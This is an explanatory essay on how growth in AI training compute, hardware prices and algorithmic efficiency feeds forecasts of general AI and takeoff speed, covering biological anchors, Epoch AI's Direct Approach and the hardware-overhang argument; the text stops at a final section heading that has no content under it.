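# How exponential growth in computing power shapes forecasts of general AI

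## What is growing, and why forecasters care

Modern AI systems learn by performing enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialized chips. The computing power this takes is called compute, and the amount developers use has grown exponentially for over a decade. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Many forecasts of general AI, meaning AI that matches skilled humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, start from that growth.

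The growth rate of compute affects forecasts of both when general AI will arrive and how fast AI will improve around that time, as it goes from automating part of human cognitive work to automating all of it and more. Forecasters call this period takeoff. Takeoff could last only months even if general AI is thirty years away, or be slow even if general AI arrives in three. To see how growth affects arrival dates, suppose general AI needs a fixed amount of compute, and estimates of that amount span a factor of 1,000. The implied dates span ten years if compute doubles every year, but only three if it grows tenfold every year. If tenfold growth continued after general AI was built, developers would have ten times as much compute for running and improving it a year later.

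The idea of a compute threshold is old. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), an economic model of AI automation, traces it to Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, who expected large breakthroughs once raw computing power reached certain levels. Forecasters also have a practical reason to focus on compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, splits the forecasting problem into how much compute will exist at a given time and what that compute will be able to do. It describes the first part as more tractable because compute has grown fairly steadily.

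### Compute and its three uses

Compute is measured in two units. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the work that went into a model. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. *GATE* gives the 2025 price of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, as about $30,000 and its speed as about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest publicly known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 16,000 H100s running at full speed for a year. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the number needed would be several times higher.

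Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute builds a model by adjusting its internal parameters until it performs well on the training data. Experiment compute tests research ideas before developers commit to a large training run. Inference compute runs the finished model for paying customers or the developer's own staff.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that training released models took about 10% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of operations than of spending, because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users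 explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference.

A developer pays for training once and can then copy the model freely, but every use of every copy requires inference compute. Training and inference compute are also partly interchangeable. A model that runs longer on a problem can match a larger model that answers quickly, and *GATE* assumes that a 10- to 100-fold increase in inference compute can replace each roughly tenfold increase in training compute. This substitution stops working after a few factors of ten, so a small model cannot match a very large one however long it runs.

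Growth in compute can mean growth in the world's stock of AI chips, in the number of chips that manufacturers add to it each year, or in the size of the largest training run, and these need not grow at the same rate. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so two thirds of the chips at the end of that year were new. If manufacturers then added the same number every year, the stock would keep rising, but its annual growth would fall from 200% to 67% and then to 40%. The size of the largest training run depends on how many chips one company can gather and how long it runs them. It can grow faster than the world's stock only while the leading companies' share of that stock is rising. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive mostly rely on the size of the largest run, whereas the number of AI workers that could operate soon after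 its arrival depends on the stock.

### Effective compute

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Effective compute combines this algorithmic progress with the growth in hardware:

effective compute = A × T

Here T is the physical compute of a training run and A is algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If A triples from one year to the next, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the second year is worth 3 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP, measured at the first year's efficiency.

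*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave an early version of the idea. It estimates that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, meaning that developers would have had to scale up the 2012 models by that much to reach 2018 capabilities. Physical compute grew by a factor of 300,000, and better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 25.

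For language models, the standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fits a formula to evaluations of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, relating a model's prediction error to its size, amount of training data and publication date. The date term captures how much smaller a newer model can be, or how much less data it can use, for the same error. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later improvements such as teaching models to reason step by step.

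A more efficient algorithm raises the output of every chip already installed, whereas a new chip design helps only those who buy the new chips. This difference matters for takeoff, and *GATE* builds it into its equations. Effective compute is harder to measure than physical compute, though. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that it is a relative quantity, which depends on which measure of performance the researcher holds fixed.

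### Google DeepMind's three factors

Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors. Compute per dollar has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades. Investment in AI hardware has multiplied by about 2.5 each year over the last decade. Algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient each year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be conservative.

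The first two factors multiply to 3.75, close to the cited fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs. Strictly, spending multiplied by compute per dollar gives the computing power of the chips added each year, not the total stock or the size of the largest run. The shortcut works well enough while growth is steady, because the stock and the yearly additions then grow at the same rate. It would mislead in a slowdown, because the additions would slow before the stock did.

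Hardware is the smallest of the three factors and the only one that resembles Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth in investment depends on how much money companies can raise and choose to spend, and growth in algorithmic efficiency depends on research.

Forecasters express growth rates as yearly multiples, doubling times, or orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained per year. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year has a doubling time of 12 × log 2 ÷ log g months and gains log₁₀ g orders of magnitude per year.

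| Factor | Yearly multiple | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5 | 20.5 months | 0.18 |
| Investment in hardware | 2.5 | 9.1 months | 0.40 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| All three | 11.25 | 3.4 months | 1.05 |
| Rounded estimate | 10 | 3.6 months | 1.00 |

Multiplying the factors' yearly multiples is equivalent to adding their orders of magnitude, so the last column shows how much each factor contributes. Algorithms supply a little under half of the total and Moore's law about a sixth. A doubling time of d months converts back to a yearly multiple of 2 raised to the power 12/d, so the eight months that Ho and colleagues found is equivalent to 2.8 times a year, with a confidence interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

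None of the three factors is certain. For hardware, Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, or grew about 1.3 times a year. A later Epoch AI comparison suggests faster growth. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, or close to 1.5 times a year over nine years. After a decade, growth of 1.5 times a year yields about four times as much compute per dollar as growth of 1.3 times. Estimates of investment growth depend on which companies are counted. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the largest cloud companies were raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and in its *Data Insights* for November that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

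Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of the three factors. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates from 1.5 times a year, for pre-training at small scale, to 10 times a year for all training methods together. If hardware and investment together contribute a fixed factor of 3.75, effective compute grows between 5.6 and 37.5 times a year. Data on the cost of running models give some support to the middle of the efficiency range. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked that cost at a fixed benchmark score, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and estimated efficiency gains of about 3 times a year for open models.

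The factors also may not multiply so neatly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most brought modest savings in compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought much larger savings, and its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale. It was about 8 times more efficient at a lenient performance target and 29 times at a stricter one that took more compute to reach. They extrapolate that two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude. If they are right, part of what forecasters record as algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs, and a slowdown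 in spending would slow that progress too. Their experiments used models of under 30 million parameters, so the figures for frontier scale rest on long extrapolations.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

All the rates above describe exponential growth, in which the growth rate is constant and every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling comes sooner. The table compares exponential and hyperbolic growth for two quantities that both start at 1 and double in the first year. In the hyperbolic case, the growth rate doubles whenever the quantity does.

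| Quantity reaches | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 8 | 3 years | 1.75 years |
| 16 | 4 years | 1.875 years |
| 1,024 | 10 years | 1.998 years |

After one year, the two quantities look the same. By the end of the second year, the hyperbolic one has grown without limit, which is what "singularity" means in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff with first discussing this kind of growth for self-improving AI, in 1985. They add that in real systems, some friction usually slows growth long before the singularity, producing an S-shaped curve.

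The kind of growth depends on feedback. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much faster researchers and AI systems would find new improvements if algorithmic efficiency were 1% higher and outside inputs, such as human labor and chips, stayed the same. If the pace of discovery rises by less than 1%, growth is slower than exponential and tapers off. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by more, the growth rate itself increases. The hyperbolic column in the table corresponds to a 2% rise.

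Physical compute has so far shown no clear sign of acceleration. Epoch AI fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to May 2024. The hyperbolic curve fit better in only 24% of resampled datasets, and in none when the analysis covered just the models that ranked among the ten largest at release. Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration altogether. Still, the case for hyperbolic growth rests mainly on what happens once AI does much of the research that improves AI, and past compute growth provides little evidence about that.

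Forecasters draw five main conclusions from this growth. Some think the supply of compute determines when general AI arrives, which will be roughly when developers can afford a large enough training run. Others think general AI still lacks the right software, and that if the software comes late, many copies will be able to run at once on the large stock of chips built by then. A third group expects compute growth at about its present rate to bring AI to human level and beyond within a few years. A fourth expects automated research to improve AI faster than hardware does, with AI systems quickly improving their own algorithms even on a fixed stock of chips. A fifth thinks compute will remain the limit on progress, because research needs experiments, experiments need chips, and chips take time and money to build.

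## The view that the supply of compute sets the date

The oldest compute-based forecasts of general AI compared computers with the brain. Forecasters estimated how many operations per second a brain performs, extended the price trend of computing to find when a machine that fast would become affordable, and took that date as the arrival of human-level AI. Later forecasters kept the price trend, but they estimated how much compute training such a system would take and gave a probability for each year instead of a single date.

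### The hardware argument

The argument has two premises: computers will match the brain's processing power on a date predictable from price trends, and software able to use that power will follow soon after.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because biologists understand its function well and robot vision programs do something similar. By his estimate, the retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

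Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, but Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023 because he thought the growth rate of computing was itself rising.

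At the 2025 price of an H100, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, a third of Moravec's requirement and one six-hundredth of Kurzweil's. If compute per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, $1,000 of hardware will meet Moravec's requirement around 2028 and Kurzweil's around 2041. Moravec's price forecast has therefore held up well. The 200-fold difference between the two requirements changes the date by only 13 years.

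Moravec also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls starting at 10¹² operations per second in the early 1970s, then reaching 10¹³ in the 1980s by counting neurons and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s by comparing volumes. The last increase hardly changed his forecast date, because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that software follows hardware. Faster hardware runs a bad program faster without making it better. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of AI research, held that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was closer to McCarthy than to Moravec. He put the hardware for one human-equivalent machine at about $10 million and expected the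 price to halve every four years. But he thought the critical bottleneck was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, which could take 1 to 50 years to develop. Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected the software to come from scanning and copying the brain. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he gave dates of about 2020 for the hardware and 2029 for the software.

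Moravec answered the critics by pointing to the history of the field. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but tight budgets kept AI researchers on machines that ran about a million instructions per second. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and within a decade programs were reading print, transcribing speech and steering vehicles across the country. The timing fits his view, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from faster machines and how much from better ideas.

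Moravec also described how hardware could produce software. As programs grew, more of their content came from examples and less from programmers. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the learning once and copy the result into every machine sold. Developers now build AI in much this way, which makes the objection much weaker. It also exposes a gap in the hardware argument, because the speed of the brain helps in estimating the computing needed to run a human-level program but is little help in estimating the computing needed to train one.

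### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to fill that gap in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called the biological anchors report. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her calculation has four inputs.

The main input is the compute requirement. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Cotra estimated how much computation the brain does, and then how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much. The answer depends on whether the network must learn tasks that last seconds or years, because each round of practice on a longer task requires more computation. She therefore used several reference points, or anchors. One of the most demanding was all the computation that animal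 brains performed over evolutionary history. She weighted the anchors by plausibility to get a probability distribution over the requirement. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she reserved 10% of the probability for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

The other inputs determine how fast developers approach the requirement. They are algorithmic progress, the price of compute, and the amount someone would be willing to spend on a single training run. For any year t:

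probability by year t = share of the requirement distribution below S × H × A

S is the spending on the run in dollars, H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020. Suppose that in some year a developer would spend $1 billion, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, and algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020. The product is 10²⁸ effective FLOP. If 20% of the distribution lies below 10²⁸, the forecast gives a 20% chance of transformative AI by that year.

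In this framework, software no longer comes automatically with better hardware, because developers must use compute to train it. The framework still assumes that they will know how to use the compute once they can afford it. One commenter on Cotra's draft thought this assumption less restrictive than it sounds, since someone who believes that data is the real bottleneck can raise their estimate of the compute required. That adjustment works formally, but a forecast no longer depends much on compute if most of its probability represents missing data or ideas.

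Cotra's median was around 2050, and in August 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040. The writer Scott Alexander examined the error in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of the report's growth rates with Epoch AI's data. Cotra assumed effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Alexander estimates that the model required effective compute to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

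Roughly three quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year where Cotra had assumed about 1.3-fold. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She assumed even slower progress for a transformative system, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a simple benchmark but not for a system nobody has built yet. She acknowledged in the report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 classifier was an easy task by 2020.

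The anchors drew most of the early criticism but mattered much less. The high and low ones roughly cancel out, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecast barely changes if only one anchor is kept, a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours to days. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that a new paradigm would make the whole calculation irrelevant. He added that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner. No such paradigm has appeared, but his conclusion that 2050 was too late looks right. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, made the criticism that has held up best. Cotra had entered price trends and algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges, which made the final distribution too narrow, with less than a 10% chance of general AI arriving as early as today's typical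 median forecast.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that used no brain estimates at all. It relied on the Direct Approach, a method by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that derives the requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's prediction error and the resources that went into training it. The law they used is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

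L is the model's error in predicting text, N its number of parameters and D the amount of training data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because human writing is not fully predictable. The other two terms are avoidable error, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

A judge must read more text to tell a model's writing from a human's as the model's avoidable error shrinks. For an ideal judge, halving the error doubles the length. Epoch AI reasoned that a model is probably transformative once a human judge would need roughly a whole scientific paper to tell its work from a scientist's. Its staff put the necessary length between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (word fragments), with 80% confidence. They also guessed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal one, so a length of 21,000 tokens,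 near the middle of the range, corresponds to about 400 tokens for the ideal judge. The scaling law converts that figure into the model size, data and compute required.

With Epoch AI's central values for α and β, halving the avoidable error takes about 90 times as much compute, so the hundredfold range in the length of text becomes a range of about 13 orders of magnitude in compute. Basing the forecast on a scaling law instead of the brain gave it a formula fitted to measurements, but left the compute requirement about as uncertain as before.

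Epoch AI treated the result as a soft upper limit and moved the distribution toward lower values, since there may be ways to automate reasoning that need less compute than imitating human text. It also reduced the probability of low requirements, because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. The rest of the model resembles Cotra's. Spending on the largest run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows until it reaches a small share of world output, while hardware and algorithms improve toward their own limits. Epoch AI ran the model many times with different draws for each input and counted how often effective compute passed the requirement by each year.

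The published figures changed several times. In July 2023 Epoch AI replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with measurements from computer vision. In October it revised the growth rates for investment and algorithms. Until January 2024 it based its charts on the assumption that transformative AI would arrive by 2100, which inflated the probability for every earlier date. After these revisions the model gave a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI described this as an extrapolation of trends, not its staff's overall view.

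### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts made by other methods have since moved in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the research organization RAND, reports that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and a year later the median was 2047. Compute-based models rerun with recent growth rates give dates centered on about 2030.

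The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasts use different milestones (Metaculus's is easier than most) and forecasters on such sites can read the compute models before they answer. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has independently replicated or systematically stress-tested the best-known compute models. Estimates of the brain's computation still vary by orders of magnitude, and the idea that brain-equivalent compute would lead to general AI is still an assumption.

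Shorter-term forecasts offer a better test, because many have already come due. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so by April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

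Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most, but some were still far too low. He predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% in September. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and that he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra also made her forecast worse by cautiously assuming that algorithmic progress would be slower than the measured rate.

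These results are better evidence about the speed of progress than about how much compute general AI requires. According to Todd, forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic output and employment by now. Cotra and Epoch AI were both forecasting AI that transforms the economy. The absence of such a transformation is weak evidence against the Direct Approach, which gave it only about a 10% chance by 2025.

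### How growth spreads probability over the years

These forecasts depend heavily on growth rates. Suppose the effective compute needed for general AI is equally likely to fall in any of the next 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, roughly the current pace, each year adds a twelfth, or 8.3 percentage points, to the probability that general AI has arrived. If effective compute only doubles each year, which is growth of 0.3 orders of magnitude, each year adds 2.5 points.

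Now suppose fast growth lasts six years and then slows, as it must if spending cannot keep multiplying. Half the probability falls within those six years, so the median date is the end of year 6. If that date passes without general AI, six orders of magnitude of compute remain, and the new median is three orders further on. The time needed to add those three orders depends on how much growth has slowed.

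| Yearly growth after year 6 | Probability per year after year 6, as seen from the start | New median if year 6 passes without general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order | 8.3% | Year 9 |
| 0.66 orders | 5.5% | Between years 10 and 11 |
| 0.3 orders | 2.5% | Year 16 |

If the median date passes without general AI, the new median is three years later if computing power has kept growing at the same rate, but ten years later if growth has slowed to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. In the slower case, the chance of general AI arriving in the coming year, given that it has not arrived yet, drops from 14% in year 6 to 5% in year 7. A forecaster can therefore put the median a few years away, see the date pass, and reasonably move it back by a decade without changing any belief about what general AI requires.

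In the middle row, investment in hardware stops growing, but compute per dollar still grows about 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. For growth to fall to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, algorithmic progress would also have to slow to about a quarter of its present pace. The longest delays therefore require a slowdown in research as well as in spending.

The Direct Approach's forecast has the same shape. It gave transformative AI about a 47% chance of arriving between 2025 and 2030, or more than 9 percentage points a year, and a 28% chance of arriving over the following two decades, or 1.4 points a year. If 2030 passes without transformative AI and nothing else changes, the chance that it will not have arrived by 2050 rises from 15% to 35%, and the chance that it will not have arrived by 2100 rises from 9% to 21%.

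Nobody has good evidence that the compute requirement is spread evenly across orders of magnitude. Forecasters can use an even spread to express ignorance about scale, but they still have to choose the width of the range. A year of tenfold growth would account for 12.5% of the probability if the range covered 8 orders of magnitude, but only 5% if it covered 20. Epoch AI's distribution is uneven because it combines several bell-shaped guesses and gives less weight to amounts of compute that developers have already tried.

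The broad conclusion holds even if the probability is spread fairly unevenly across orders of magnitude. When growth falls from 1 order of magnitude a year to 0.3, compute grows by 3.3 times as many orders in a fast year as in a slow one. A fast year is therefore more likely to bring general AI unless each order reached after the slowdown is more than 3.3 times as likely to contain the requirement. Suppose each of the later six orders in the example is twice as likely to contain it as each of the first six. A fast year still has a 5.6% chance of bringing general AI, compared with 3.3% for a slow year. But only a third of the probability now falls in the fast years, and the median moves from year 6 to year 11. Forecasters who expect general AI before the slowdown thus need some reason besides fast growth to think the requirement is fairly close. One such reason is that capabilities have recently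 arrived ahead of forecast, though how close this suggests general AI is depends on what further compute makes possible.

A larger problem is that the requirement may lie outside the range. If a forecaster reserves 10% of the probability for obstacles that compute cannot remove, similar to Cotra's reserve, the probability of success in each fast year falls from 8.3% to 7.5%. After six years without success, the 10% has grown to 18%, so each missed date should move the forecaster somewhat closer to McCarthy's view.

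The example also assumes that general AI will arrive as soon as compute is sufficient. Epoch AI was more careful when it adjusted for past failures. It treated arrival as a matter of chance, with odds that improve with the size of the training run and accumulate over time. A year of training at a given scale without success is then only partial evidence that the scale is too small, since developers may not yet have found the right way to use that much compute.

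## The view that late software would meet a large stock of chips

If McCarthy was right that AI lacks ideas more than it lacks machines, chips will keep accumulating while researchers look for the ideas. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered this possibility in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They started from a version of the hardware argument in which human-level software follows cheap human-level computing power within two decades and arrives before 2060. They argued that doubts about the software affect the expected speed of takeoff as well as its date.

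### Early and smooth, or late and sharp

If software is easy and hardware is the limit, someone will build general AI as soon as a large enough computer exists. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, expected that computer to be close to the largest that researchers could afford, on the scale of Google's servers. Little computing power would remain for a second copy. The developers could add copies only as fast as they could add hardware, so progress would begin at about the pace of Moore's law.

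Now suppose software is the limit. Hardware passes the level that general AI needs and keeps growing for years while researchers are stuck on the software. When they succeed, one copy takes up only a small part of the available hardware, so they can immediately run many copies, or a much faster or larger version. This situation is called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as one in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives. The hardware can be busy with other work, as long as its owners can switch it over.

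An optimist about software should therefore expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, while a pessimist should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff, because any delay in the software gives hardware more time to grow. He also saw some evidence for the pessimists. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically.

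A late, smooth takeoff is easier to defend than Sandberg suggested. If general AI needs far more compute than the brain estimates imply, as Cotra's evolutionary anchor allows, hardware could remain the limit for decades. The stock of chips could also stop growing long before the software arrives, and further delay would then not increase the number of AI copies it could run. Or software could improve in many small steps, each using more of the chips, so that the final step to general AI has a smaller effect. Since 2010, AI has developed more in this way than through a single late breakthrough.

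### The number of copies on the first day

The size of an overhang depends on how fast the stock of chips grows and how long the software is delayed. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and the software arrives n years after the hardware could first run it, gⁿ times as many copies can run on the first day as could have run without the delay.

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months*, estimated for Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI's more recent figures are lower. The capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. If this continues, growth in the total stock will also settle at about 2.5 a year. The table also includes growth by a factor of 1.5 a year, roughly what better chips would provide in the long run if spending on them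 stayed flat.

| Delay | Copies at 1.5 times a year | Copies at 2.5 times a year | Copies at 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 years | 3.4 | 16 | 36 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 98 | 390 |

A company with enough chips for 1,000 copies at the start of a five-year delay could run 98,000 or 390,000 by the end if its stock grew as fast as the world's. With flat spending, it could run only about 7,600. A large overhang therefore requires investors to keep buying more chips for years without getting general AI. They might if less capable AI earns enough money. But a long stall in research could discourage them, so the longest delay would not necessarily produce the largest overhang.

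More efficient ways of running models would allow even more copies to run. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Five years of 4.6-fold annual growth would allow about 2,000 times as many copies. A general AI with a new design might not benefit from the full increase, because engineers would have developed many of the efficiency improvements for older models.

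### What extra copies add

Sandberg noted that extra hardware could make an AI faster, smarter or more numerous. Copying is the simplest option because it requires no further research. A developer can give each of 390 copies a separate job, or have them all attempt the same problem and keep the best answer, which works well when answers are easy to check. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate for Epoch AI by Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), adds that copies could share what they learn on the job and so accumulate knowledge much faster than people do.

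But 390 copies cannot finish a job sooner if each step has to wait for the previous one, and they may all fail at a problem that is too hard for any one of them. The extra chips could instead speed up a single copy, but only so far, because a language model writes its text one piece at a time. They could also make it somewhat smarter by letting it work longer on each problem. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute helps as much as a roughly fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training compute. By that rule, using a 390-fold overhang to let one system think longer would help about as much as a 65-fold larger training run, if the benefits of longer thinking continued that far.

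The limits of copying are also a problem for the late, sharp scenario. Sandberg attributed the slow progress of software to steps that must happen in sequence, and doubted that 10,000 researchers could achieve in one year what 1,000 achieve in ten. The same doubt applies to thousands of copies of an AI researcher. If research is that hard to divide, the copies could take over much ordinary work at once but would improve AI itself far more slowly than their number suggests.

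### The argument under present conditions

Shulman and Sandberg's early scenario leaves almost no spare hardware when general AI arrives. Modern AI is different because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about 8 to run. The commenter added that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the training chips can run three times as many copies. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) expects that the hardware used to train such a general AI will be able to run millions of copies. Even an early takeoff could therefore begin with a jump in the number of AI workers before growth slows to the pace of new hardware.

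Denain and colleagues estimated how many workers OpenAI's chips could already replace in 2025, counting only the tasks that AI could do. They put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day of human work, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Seven million is well under 1% of the world's workforce, but it is hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people employed at frontier AI companies. An overhang of this size would matter much more for AI research than for the wider economy, at least at first.

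The first general AI might be much more expensive to run than GPT-5. Forethought points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference compute for each task, its developer can run only 1% as many copies, and each might cost more than a human worker. In the earlier example, the number of copies would fall from 390 to about four. But these costs would probably fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, while *The Price of Progress* found that the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year. At these rates, a system that started at 100 times a human wage would match that wage in 1.8 to 2.9 years. High running costs would therefore spread the jump over two or three years, which is still fast.

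Most AI chips are also already in use. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for them still exceeded supply, though *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh 2026), a newsletter article, pointed to early signs of slack that month, with Anthropic returning chips and SpaceX cutting its rental prices. Most AI compute probably lies outside the frontier labs, so a developer with general AI would usually have to take chips from paying customers or outbid other companies for them. It could often afford to do so. Denain and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 could do a debugging task for $1 to $10 that would take a software engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100. High demand therefore makes an overhang expensive to use but doesn't remove it. It also reduces the net gain, because chips that switch to general AI stop doing their previous work.

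Training clusters are easier to redirect, because the developer already controls them and they become available when training ends. But a developer that uses the whole cluster to run copies cannot train the next model on it at the same time, so it would have to weigh the copies' work against having a better model sooner.

### Whether a pause stores up a jump

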